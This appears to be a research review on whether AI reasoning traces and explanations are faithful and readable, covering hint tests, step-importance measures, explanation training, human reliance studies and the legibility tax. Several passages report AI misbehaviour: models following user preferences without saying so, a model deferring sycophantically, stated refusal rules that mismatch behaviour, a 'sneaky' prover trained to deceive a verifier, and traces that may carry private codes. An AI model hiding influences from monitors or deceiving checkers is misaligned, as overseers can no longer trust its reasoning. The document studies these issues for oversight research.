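Here F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and D is the share of those answers whose trace states the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of their traces state the decision, unstated adoption is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

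All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

The absolute rates should be treated with some caution. Each scenario comes with two opposite preferences, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched the supplied one, so some matches may be coincidental. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

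### Which steps of a trace matter

Hint experiments judge a trace as a whole. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of its individual steps. They treat the language model as a policy, each reasoning step as an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. The reward is 1 if the model ends with the same answer as in the original trace and 0 if it does not. The value V(s) is then the probability of reaching that answer from state s, and Q(s, a) is the probability after the model adds step a. The importance of the step is its advantage:

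A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Actor-critic methods use the same quantity, the advantage, to decide which actions to reinforce. A step with a positive advantage made the final answer more likely than a typical continuation would have, and a step with a negative advantage made it less likely.

The researchers estimate the probabilities by cutting the trace at each step and having the model continue from that point 50 times. In one geometry problem, the trace contains two similar remarks about a possible error. After the first, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", the probability of the model's final answer does not change. The second is "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The model then checks the assignment and finds a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52% to about 94%. The second remark is more specific, but a reader could not tell from its wording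 that the answer depends on it.

With fifty yes-or-no results, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so among hundreds of steps, many would seem important by chance. The researchers therefore look for jumps after which the probability stays near its new level. They call a step consequential if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points.

The researchers studied Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions, and found that few steps were consequential by this standard. On the main test problems, only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were. Responses to easier problems were less likely to contain any consequential step, which makes sense if the model was going to reach the answer anyway.

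However, a step can be useful even if its advantage is low. Suppose a model always begins a problem by working out the same intermediate result. Every continuation from just before that step will include it in some form, so its advantage is zero, even if the model would fail without it. Du and colleagues discuss a case of this kind and regard zero as the right score, because the step adds nothing to what the policy would have done anyway. But a person who wants the reasons for an answer may still count the step as one of them.

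Turning on the smallest model's longer "thinking" mode raised the share of responses that were likely at every point to end correctly from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. I am less persuaded by this conclusion because the continuations include the reasoning that is still to come, so a high starting value shows only that nearly any trace the model writes will reach the answer.

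They next tested whether a reader could find the consequential steps from the text. Language models acting as judges could do better than chance, but even the best scored far below the ceiling set by noise in the measurements. Other models, trained as critics on the measured probabilities, did much better when the final answer was wrong. In those cases, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. When the final answer was right, the figure was 8% to 16%, against a ceiling of 72%.

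Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. In a correct response, the consequential steps are those where the model finds the solution. These are the steps a person would most want to identify, but they are hard to recognize from their wording.

In the same measurements, a hint raised the smallest model's agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95% on questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The share of its responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The hint usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so a trace could pass the hint test by acknowledging the hint even if none of its steps changed the answer.

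This method takes a lot of compute. A trace of 300 steps requires 15,000 continuations, and testing an agent that acts in the world would also require a simulator in which to continue each episode.

### Running an explanation as a program

When an explanation describes a whole policy, a computer can do the prediction test instead of a reader. Terra and colleagues do this by running their sentences as rules. The best version weights each rule by how often the agent took the rule's action when its condition held. If a condition held in 40 recorded states and the agent tilted an antenna up in 30 of them, the weight for tilting up is 0.75. The program adds up the weights of the matching rules for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

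The researchers score the rules on fidelity, which is how often they give the same action as the original agent in recorded states. They also measure the return the rules earn when controlling the environment alone. In CartPole, a pole-balancing game, the rules matched 73% of the network's actions on average but earned only 17% of the highest return. A few wrong moves at critical moments end the game, even when the rules get many routine moves right. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine must climb a hill, rules that divided each variable into five levels matched 92% of the actions and completed some episodes. In Lunar Lander, the rules matched 41% of the actions and failed.

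The rules that match an agent's actions most closely do not always perform best. In a simulated network of phone antennas, rules that matched 80% of the original agent's actions earned a return of 10.1. Cruder rules that matched only 70% earned 10.9, close to the agent's own 11.1. A good return shows that the rules could replace the agent, but not that they describe it accurately. Even rules that match the agent closely may not give its real reasons. If interference and signal quality always change together, a rule about interference can match every action of an agent that responds only to signal quality.

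### Rewarding accurate explanations

A test that produces a score can also be used as a reward. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues have a model describe how it handles a type of request and, in a separate conversation, respond to a request of that type. The reward is high when the description fits the response.

When a model's statement about its behaviour disagrees with what it does, training can change either one. In one example, the model stated that it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Explanation training changes the statement until it predicts what the model does, and limits any change in the behaviour. Behaviour training keeps the statement and teaches the model to follow it. A developer can also combine the two methods, using a number λ between 0 and 1 to set the weight on behaviour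 training.

To test the results, another language model acted as an auditor. It read the model's rules and wrote requests that, according to those rules, the model should refuse or answer. The first column of results below shows how many of the expected refusals happened. The second comes from a separate set of borderline requests, where the auditor predicted the model's response with and without the rules:

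gain = (accuracy with rules − accuracy without rules) / (1 − accuracy without rules)

A gain of 1 means that the rules removed every error, and a negative gain means that they misled the auditor.

| Training | Expected refusals that happened | Gain from reading the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 |
| Explanation only | 92% | 0.81 |
| Behaviour only | 62% | −0.29 |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 |

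Explanation training raised the first figure from 36% to 92%, while the auditor's predictions of which requests the model would answer stayed 99% accurate. The model had stopped saying it would refuse requests that it would in fact answer. Behaviour training improved safety more, reducing the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%, and its rules remained a poor guide to borderline cases.

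A model can easily earn the reward with a vague rule. Models often drifted towards giving "be safe" as their principle, which fits almost any response. The researchers therefore asked for specific conditions and used a jury of language-model judges with different ethical outlooks, which should disagree about how to apply a vague rule. The method also needs examples from both sides of a rule, but Qwen3-8B complied with requests so readily that its rules had few refusals to explain.

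A second experiment, which needed no judges, had the model simulate flips of named coins and state each coin's probability of heads. Training the model to make its flips and stated probabilities agree on 40 coins raised R², a measure of that agreement, from 0.24 to 0.64 on other coins.

While *Self-CTRL* trains general statements about behaviour, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains the reasoning behind individual answers. A simulator reads the model's reasoning on a question that includes a hint and predicts how the model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, then learns to write reasoning of that kind.

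In one question, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and says they think it wasn't. After training, the model reasons that eating it was inconsiderate, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Its answer defers to the user as much as before, but the deference now appears in its trace. On a set of logic questions, this training raised a monitor's detection rate for hint-driven answers from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

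Cheah and colleagues use a simpler reward. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions an inserted word or phrase that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. If half of the insertions changed the answer and the two kinds of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that explanations correctly mentioned or omitted the insertion in about 83% of cases. A model trained only to predict which insertions would change its answer learned to detect the influence but still left it out of its explanations. The model writes these explanations after it has answered, so they are post-hoc even when they are accurate.

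Both kinds of training carry over to similar cases much better than to different ones. Hase and Potts's method was scored from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines detecting a hint's influence with avoiding false alarms. Training raised the score from 34 to 72 for new hints that recommend an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. When the new question was a general variation on the original, such as asking for the least instead of the most, a separate round of training improved predictions by about 2 points at best.

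Cheah and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.691 on unfamiliar question sets with the same type of insertion. When the insertions changed from random words to users' opinions, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.178, and Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer. Their reward also relies on records, made before training, of which insertions changed the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's answers shifting to fit those records rather than from better explanations.

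These methods reward what a model writes about its reasons, which OpenAI avoids doing with reasoning traces. This is less risky than using a grader that prefers good-looking thoughts, because the reward depends on a measured effect on the answer. But the reward covers only influences that somebody has measured. For example, a monitor could come to trust a model trained to acknowledge a professor's recommendation, even if the model still doesn't mention a note that told it which answer to avoid.

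## What people gain from the explanations

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to its reader. To find out what readers gain, researchers have asked people which explanation they prefer, had them predict an agent's behaviour, or measured their performance on a task. Researchers can check predictions and score task performance, but a preference has no right answer. People who cannot see how an agent works can only judge whether its explanation sounds convincing. In the second *Frogger* study, participants had confidence in explanations of moves that no agent had chosen.

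Preferences still matter, because people may ignore an explanation they find confusing or tedious. They are also easy to collect, and they make up much of the evidence from human participants on agents that are explainable by design.

### Which explanation people prefer

Peng and colleagues recruited 40 people online to judge HEX-RL, the agent that stores its knowledge as short facts. Each person read 10 pairs of explanations for moves in three text adventures. One explanation in each pair gave the facts with the highest attention weights, and the other quoted the part of the game's text with the highest weights. For each pair, participants chose which explanation gave them more confidence in the move, which seemed more human, and which better helped them understand why the agent made it.

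Most people preferred the facts on all three questions, but the quotations were often poor explanations. When the agent used a key in *Library*, the quotation was "The shelves are nearly bare", while the facts were that the agent had the key and could interact with it. The people who preferred quotations found them more intuitive, though often incoherent, and found the facts robotic. The result suggests that readers prefer relevant facts to irrelevant sentences.

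The answers to the three questions also rose and fell together. The correlation between how human an explanation seemed and how much it helped people understand was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Participants may have answered all three questions according to how much they liked an explanation overall.

In a separate study, participants read a recorded game and its goal, then rated explanations from 1 to 5. The longer explanations, which justify a step by what it makes possible later, scored about the same as the step-by-step ones for confidence, human-likeness, clarity and ease of reading. They scored higher only on helping readers understand the sequence of actions in light of the goal. One statement they rated was that they could match the agent's score by following the explanation. Having participants play the game with the explanation would have tested this directly.

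Another 30 people compared versions of the longer explanations that used different filters. Adding the filter that favours the steps a human player would take made the explanations more convincing and easier to understand, perhaps because readers would have played the same way.

In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 40 people about RBRL, an agent that selects a written rule before each action. Participants read a description of a situation, then the actions and explanations of RBRL and of an agent that reasoned without rules. They did not know which agent was which, and could prefer either explanation or neither. The researchers received 21 valid responses about heat alerts and 20 about monitoring devices for mothers in a Ugandan hospital. Most participants preferred RBRL's explanations in both tasks, by a wider margin for the monitoring devices.

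Participants also saw each agent's decision, so a better decision may have made the explanation for it look better. In one case, a new patient needed a device and one of the five devices was free. An agent that took a device from another patient would have looked careless, however well it explained its decision.

Participants also reported which explanations contained invented information. For the monitoring devices, 42.4% of responses named the agent without rules, and far fewer named RBRL. A language model asked the same question also judged the agent without rules to be worse, but it named that agent 81.7% of the time. This difference matters for RBRL because its training uses a language model's judgement of its rules.

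The survey covered the explanation that RBRL writes after acting, so it says little about how people would respond to the selected rule.

### Predicting what a car will do

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, measured preference and prediction in the same study. In their system, a person describes a strategy in ordinary language, and a network translates the description into a decision tree. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the tree to earn more reward. The system can show the improved policy as a tree or as sentences built from a template.

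In the study, 231 people recruited online watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway. They then watched short clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without an explanation and then with one. Each person received one of four kinds of explanation: the decision tree, another person's description of it, a simplified and indented version of that description, or a short computer program.

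The researchers combined accuracy and confidence in one score:

score = Σ c₂δ₂ − Σ c₁δ₁

Each sum covers four predictions. The subscript 1 marks predictions made before the explanation, and 2 marks those made with it. Confidence, c, runs from 0.2 to 1, and δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose someone first gets two predictions right and two wrong, all with a confidence of 0.6. Their first sum is 0. With the explanation, they get three right and one wrong, all with a confidence of 0.8, so their second sum is 3 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.6, and their score is 1.6. Someone who became more confident but no more accurate would gain nothing in this example, and would lose points if most of their predictions were wrong.

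The table compares the tree and the program with the simplified text. The figures are estimates from a statistical model that accounted for participants' backgrounds.

| Explanation | Prediction score | Rated usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2.5 points higher | 29 points lower |
| Program | 1.4 points higher | 48 points lower |

By the same kind of estimate, people with the tree got about 1.3 more of their four predictions right than people with the simplified text, but they rated the tree as less useful. A designer who relied on the ratings would therefore choose the text, even though it led to less accurate predictions.

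The best type of explanation also depended on the reader. Among people with little computer science experience, those given the simplified text predicted the car's behaviour better than those given the tree or the program. One participant complained that the program made them "second guess" their first answer.

These results don't show that text is a poor way to explain a policy. A person wrote the text, and it may have conveyed less than the tree, which contained every test the car applied. Sentences generated directly from the tree might have done better. The trees were also at most four levels deep, and a much larger tree could be harder to use than a good summary.

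Some participants saw a video in which the car reached the finish, and others saw it crash, although the same policy controlled the car in both. Those who saw it finish viewed the explanation more favourably but did not predict the car's behaviour any better. Ratings of an explanation can evidently reflect how the agent happened to perform as well as the quality of the explanation.

### Summaries written after training

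Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, found a similar split between preference and understanding. In their post-hoc system, SySLLM, a simple program puts an agent's recorded play into words, and a language model then summarises it. The system generates several summaries and picks one that is neither too general nor too tied to particular details.

The SySLLM study used three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One saw a wide area, one saw only a three-by-three area, and one acted at random. After exclusions, the study had 192 participants. Each watched two minutes of an agent's play, then compared SySLLM's text summary with a video of important and varied moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an established method. Of the participants, 75.5% chose the text.

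Participants then used either text summaries or highlight videos to pick out the matching agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than chance, and the difference between them was not statistically significant for any of the three agents. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 96 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. Text did not clearly help people recognise the agent, despite the strong preference for it.

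People who read the text about the agent with the narrow view were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate. Comments in a longer version of the paper, *From Actions to Words* (2025), suggest one reason why text inspires confidence. One participant liked that the summary explained why the agent "seems to turn random corners". Another believed it revealed "many strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall.

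The trained agents were neural networks, with no explicit instructions for their behavior in their code. SySLLM had access only to descriptions of what the agents saw, what they did and the rewards they received, so the language model had to infer any reasons it gave for their behavior. Some participants valued these reasons, although the system had less evidence for them than for the rest of the summary.

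Admoni and colleagues also had six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watch the agents and write their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into separate claims and gave 1 point for a match and half a point for a partial match. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' claims, and the students supported 84% of SySLLM's. The students all rejected SySLLM's claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

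The students noticed different things, and for one agent SySLLM covered 50% of one student's claims and 92% of another's. When SySLLM made a claim that a student had not, the student only had to read it and decide whether to agree, which is easier than noticing the behaviour unaided. Both scores concern what the agents appeared to do on video, so they don't show whether the summaries correctly explain why the agents acted that way.

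### Doing a task better

Srivastava and colleagues found the clearest practical benefits when they gave people the rules that PLLB writes by comparing an agent's best and worst episodes. They asked 50 university students to get through a maze in as few steps as possible. The students could see only the squares they had visited and the walls they had bumped into. One group had no help, another received a rule from a different maze with the same colour scheme, and a third received a picture of that maze with an arrow on every square showing the agent's best move.

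Students given a rule needed fewer steps than either of the other groups. They also rated their help as more useful than students given the picture rated theirs.

The picture was at a disadvantage, however, because most of its arrows applied only to the old maze. The students had to work out for themselves that the colours carried over, while the rule had already picked them out. A small picture with a downward arrow on a red square might have worked just as well, so the benefit may come more from leaving out irrelevant information than from using words.

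In the second study, 20 people rebuilt pictures made of coloured shapes. Each person worked from five of the language model's original descriptions and five that it wrote while following a PLLB rule. The originals could be hard to use because they mixed several ways of giving coordinates. People worked faster and more accurately with the rule-guided descriptions.

Only 55% of the 20 people preferred the descriptions that consistently made the group faster and more accurate. They called these descriptions "more direct and less ambiguous". Another 10% found both kinds equally easy, and the remaining 35% preferred the originals because they allowed more freedom. If the researchers had asked only for preferences, they would have missed the gain in speed and accuracy.

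The third study reversed the roles by having twelve people describe photographs of birds for an image generator. Six of them had a rule to follow. One person without a rule wrote "A barbed wire is an uncomfortable stop for a bird". Another, who had a rule about describing coloration, mentioned the red chest and black wings of the bird in the same photograph. The rules led to significantly better images when the score depended on colour or species, but the evidence of improvement was weaker for background. With six people in each group and three properties to test, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

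A rule can help someone with a task without explaining the agent. The students benefited from "go south on red" because it was true of the maze, and it would have helped them just as much if the agent had ignored the colours and learned its route square by square, as the ordinary Q-learning agent in the maze experiment did. A faithful explanation of a bad policy could even make a person perform worse if they followed it as advice. Task performance shows whether the text is useful for that task, but asking a person to predict the agent's actions is a better test of whether they understand it.

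### When an explanation makes a mistake convincing

An agent's explanation matters most when the agent is wrong and a person could stop it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. For example, a doctor overrelies on AI by accepting its diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. The researchers record how often people use the system's predictions and separately ask how much they trust it, to compare their stated trust with their behavior.

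*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Written explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent or the response included sources.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which explanations increased reliance, and notes that people respond more to a model's consistency than to its correctness. Training a model to write more consistent explanations may therefore remove one of the few warning signs that readers notice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent, persuasive language could also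 strengthen people's tendency to defer to machines.

An improvement in average performance can hide this problem. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, of which 90 are right, and a person accepts or rejects each one. The numbers below are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
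| Decisions the person judged correctly | 78 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

The person judges more decisions correctly with explanations, but also approves three more of the agent's mistakes. If the agent is assigning medical devices, those three mistakes could do more harm than the nine unnecessary rejections that the explanations prevented.

The studies of reinforcement-learning agents described here do not report whether explanations make people more or less likely to spot an agent's bad moves. HEX-RL's evaluation counts greater confidence in the agent's choice as a benefit, regardless of whether the choice was good. Researchers could easily make the comparison by showing people some of the agent's bad moves with and without explanations.

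Srivastava and colleagues warn that PLLB's rules could create false trust where safety is at stake, and suggest that people verify the rules before using them for important decisions. Tec and colleagues likewise list overreliance among RBRL's risks and call for experts in the field to validate its rules. Checking the rules would not be enough for RBRL's final explanations, because the language model could misapply a rule that an expert had approved, such as one about the heat index, and then write a persuasive justification.

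### Comparing the two kinds of text directly

The people in these studies had little at stake. Tambwekar and colleagues paid each participant $4, and Admoni and colleagues offered a £1 bonus for identifying all the agents correctly. A nurse deciding whether to move a monitor from one patient to another has more reason to question an explanation, but less time to do it. Results from online volunteers and students may not apply in such settings, where people might question explanations either more or less than the participants did.

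Studies of agents whose text feeds into their decisions or training also had few participants. Across the studies of HEX-RL, RBRL and PLLB, the largest group was the 50 students in the maze experiment, who were divided between three conditions. In the SySLLM study, experts who knew about reinforcement learning checked the summaries, but nobody measured whether the summaries helped them supervise or repair an agent.

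None of these experiments shows whether people benefit more from text that an agent used to decide or from text that another system wrote afterwards. HEX-RL's second study comes closest, because it compares step-by-step explanations, which use facts from the agent's input, with longer explanations based on an analysis of finished games. People rated the longer explanations better at conveying the agent's goal, but those explanations could also draw on later events, and the study measured only ratings.

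Kintsugi, the agent that acts by executing written rules, would allow a fairer test. One group could read the rules it used for each action, and another could read a language model's summary of the same episodes. Both groups would then predict its actions in new situations and decide when to stop it. Because the agent would be the same for both groups, any difference in their success would come from the text. The summary might be easier to read, and the experiment would show whether that makes up for its weaker connection to the agent's decisions.

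## What readability costs in task performance

Readable text can lower an agent's return, and a designer has to weigh that loss against whatever people gain from the text. The performance gap measures the loss as the return of the best comparable unconstrained agent minus the return of the agent that must work through readable text. The gap is negative if the readable agent does better.

### Why the gap can be negative

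An unconstrained agent could adopt any policy, including the readable ones. With J(π) for the expected return of policy π, it follows that:

max J(π) over readable policies ≤ max J(π) over all policies

Restricting an agent to readable policies cannot raise the best return it could achieve with unlimited training. But real training is limited, and an agent with fewer policies to search may find a good one sooner.

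Suppose an agent meets one of eight equally likely states, numbered 1 to 8, and has to go left or right. Left is correct in states 1 to 4 and in state 7, and right is correct in the others. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. A readable agent that can use only a rule with one threshold does best by going left in states 1 to 4 and right in states 5 to 8. It is wrong only in state 7, so its average reward is 7/8, or 0.875.

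The unconstrained agent keeps a lookup table with the correct action for every state it has seen. It guesses in the other states, so after seeing k states it averages 0.5 + k/16.

| States seen | Lookup table | Best one-threshold rule | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 6 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.875 | +0.125 |

The gap changes sign during training, so a single measurement can support either conclusion, depending on when it is taken. The readable agent also has to learn where to put its threshold. If it has seen only states 1, 2, 7 and 8, a rule that fits them is to go left in every state below 7, but this rule fails in states 5 and 6 and earns 0.75, no more than the table.

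The inequality assumes that both agents have the same information and do the same amount of computation. An agent that writes before it acts does extra computation, so it may be able to carry out policies that an agent that has to answer at once cannot.

### Three sources of cost

Some of the performance loss comes from what words cannot express. The translators that communicated through English produced worse German than one that did not use English, and NLAC's written critiques predicted success less well than a numerical critic did. RBRL performed worse than PPO on two of three tasks, although PPO had 50 times as many training steps.

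Some of the performance loss also comes from the effort spent on keeping text readable. In MiniRTS, an executor trained on three sets of rules to preserve the meaning of its commands won fewer games than one given the same amount of training on a single set. In RBRL, adding a reward for good rules reduced task reward only slightly or not at all.

The third source is extra computation, such as NLRL's additional games and repeated calls to a language model. With a fixed budget, that computation could have gone into more training.

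By contrast, HEX-RL, the MiniRTS agent with natural-language commands, and Thought Cloning outperformed similar agents that lacked their facts, commands or thoughts, respectively. But each also had other help or extra training data that the comparison agent lacked, so none of these results isolates the effect of readability. Experiments that reward or restrict the text itself come closer to isolating it.

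### Rewarding a single language

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with rewards for correct answers and for a required format, with no constraint on the content of its reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

For the next model, R1, the developers began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a language-consistency reward:

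reward for language = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The developers scored each reasoning trace by the share of its words that were in the target language, and added this score directly to the rest of the reward. If the target is English, a 200-word trace with 180 English words would earn 0.9. They report that adding this score slightly lowered performance. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little. They kept the language reward because people prefer the resulting text. It measures only which language the words are in, so a string of unrelated English words would also score 1.

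Mixing languages may help a model with hard problems. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more on harder problems. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a bilingual model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points when researchers made it reason only in Chinese on Chinese questions. The same restriction raised accuracy on questions from a Chinese school exam, and the researchers attribute the gain to the model being stronger in Chinese on those problems.

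Some of the performance that models appear to lose by reasoning in a consistent language is therefore lost because they are weaker in that language. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that a small multilingual model became more accurate without its language reward but answered every question in English, so an English speaker would have lost no readability. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a project that moved a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss in performance. It also notes that two later reasoning models, Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, use language-consistency rewards.

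### The legibility tax

A reasoning trace written in a single language can still be hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems to measure how making solutions easy to check affects performance. When the reward depended only on the answer, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several times, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training progressed. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

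The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then train the prover to convince the verifier, using correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions and learns to spot subtler mistakes.

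After several rounds, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as easily as the original model's. By then the prover was much more accurate than the original, but less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall, which they measured directly, a legibility tax.

The way the reward is calculated may explain some of the lost performance. Suppose the verifier gives three helpful solutions to one problem scores of 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting the average leaves 1, 0 and −1. The first solution earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The other two earn −1 even if they are correct, because they were not more convincing than average. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

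Some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to readability. One network played both the helpful and the deceptive prover, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning to deceive had changed the weights that the two roles share. Training worked with a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with one that had a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check.

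Kirchner and colleagues mention that a model could avoid losing accuracy to readability by reasoning freely and then writing a separate solution for the reader. However, the readable solution would then be a post-hoc explanation.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found no such loss in task performance when they rewarded two other properties of a trace. The first is how much the answer depends on the trace, which they measure by cutting the trace short, as Lanham and colleagues did. The second is whether the trace is sufficient, meaning that another model gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

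Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks. When they rewarded only correct answers, dependence on the reasoning trace fell on 19 tasks and the trace's sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the reasoning had added little. When they added a reward for either property, the traces improved on both and accuracy stayed about the same.

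Examples worked even better on eight tasks where outcome training had left both measures near zero. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, without seeing the final answers. Accuracy then reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% with no examples. The performance gap was negative, but the traces also taught the model how to approach the tasks, as the solver's plans did in Thought Cloning.

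These results are compatible with the legibility tax because the two experiments rewarded different things. A small verifier that has to detect deliberate mistakes is harder to satisfy than a model that only has to find the same answer. A model can make a trace look sufficient by repeating the question in it. Yu and colleagues tested for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

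### Traces that people cannot read

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that some loss of readability is unavoidable. They measure a model's drift by how far its probabilities for traces and answers differ from those of human writers:

drift = average over x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here x is a question, P is the distribution of human text, and π is the model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows without limit as the model stops producing text that people write.

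They prove that training on correct answers does not limit drift, because the reward does not depend on the trace. This is also why "push red" could change its meaning in the signalling game. They also prove that imitating a fixed set of examples does limit drift, and that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward.

The second result is weaker than it sounds because the measure covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people give the right answer to a question 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. For a model that errs with probability ε, the drift in the answer alone is:

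0.9 × ln(0.9 / (1 − ε)) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / ε)

This is 0 when ε is 0.1, about 0.14 when ε is 0.01, and about 0.60 when ε is 0.0001. The model counts as drifting just because it makes fewer mistakes than people, even if every sentence of its trace is plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model kept writing human traces but gave correct answers to problems people usually get wrong, it would have to be using the words in a new sense. That doesn't follow if the model writes the rare trace that is both readable and correct. They also leave open how much reward the model would lose under a given limit, and they did not test this theorem experimentally.

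The experiments compare reinforcement learning with imitation on school mathematics. Three other small models predicted each trace's answer from part of the trace, without the question. The last column shows how much better they did on traces from reinforcement learning than on traces from imitation, summed over ten lengths of trace. A negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

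| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, imitation | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Llama, Gemma and Qwen could all stay readable without losing accuracy. For Llama and Gemma, the more accurate models produced the more readable traces. For Qwen, reinforcement learning raised accuracy without making the traces harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller say the results differed because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to discover new behaviour. The difference supports their account of when drift occurs.

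The drift in these small models was mild. One Llama trace confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Larger models sometimes write passages that look like nonsense. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found such passages inside otherwise valid traces and saw performance drop considerably after removing them. Performance could have dropped because the passages held information in a private code, because they gave the model more steps in which to compute, or merely because removing them left an unfamiliar gap. Replacing the passages with a plain-English version would test more directly how much readability reduces performance.

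### When a weaker model reads the trace

If stronger models need less readable traces, legibility should fall as accuracy rises across models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this with 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models with public weights. They gave two small models the first 2% to 100% of a trace and had them finish the problem. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across these lengths. They used only problems that all the large models had solved, drawn from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic.

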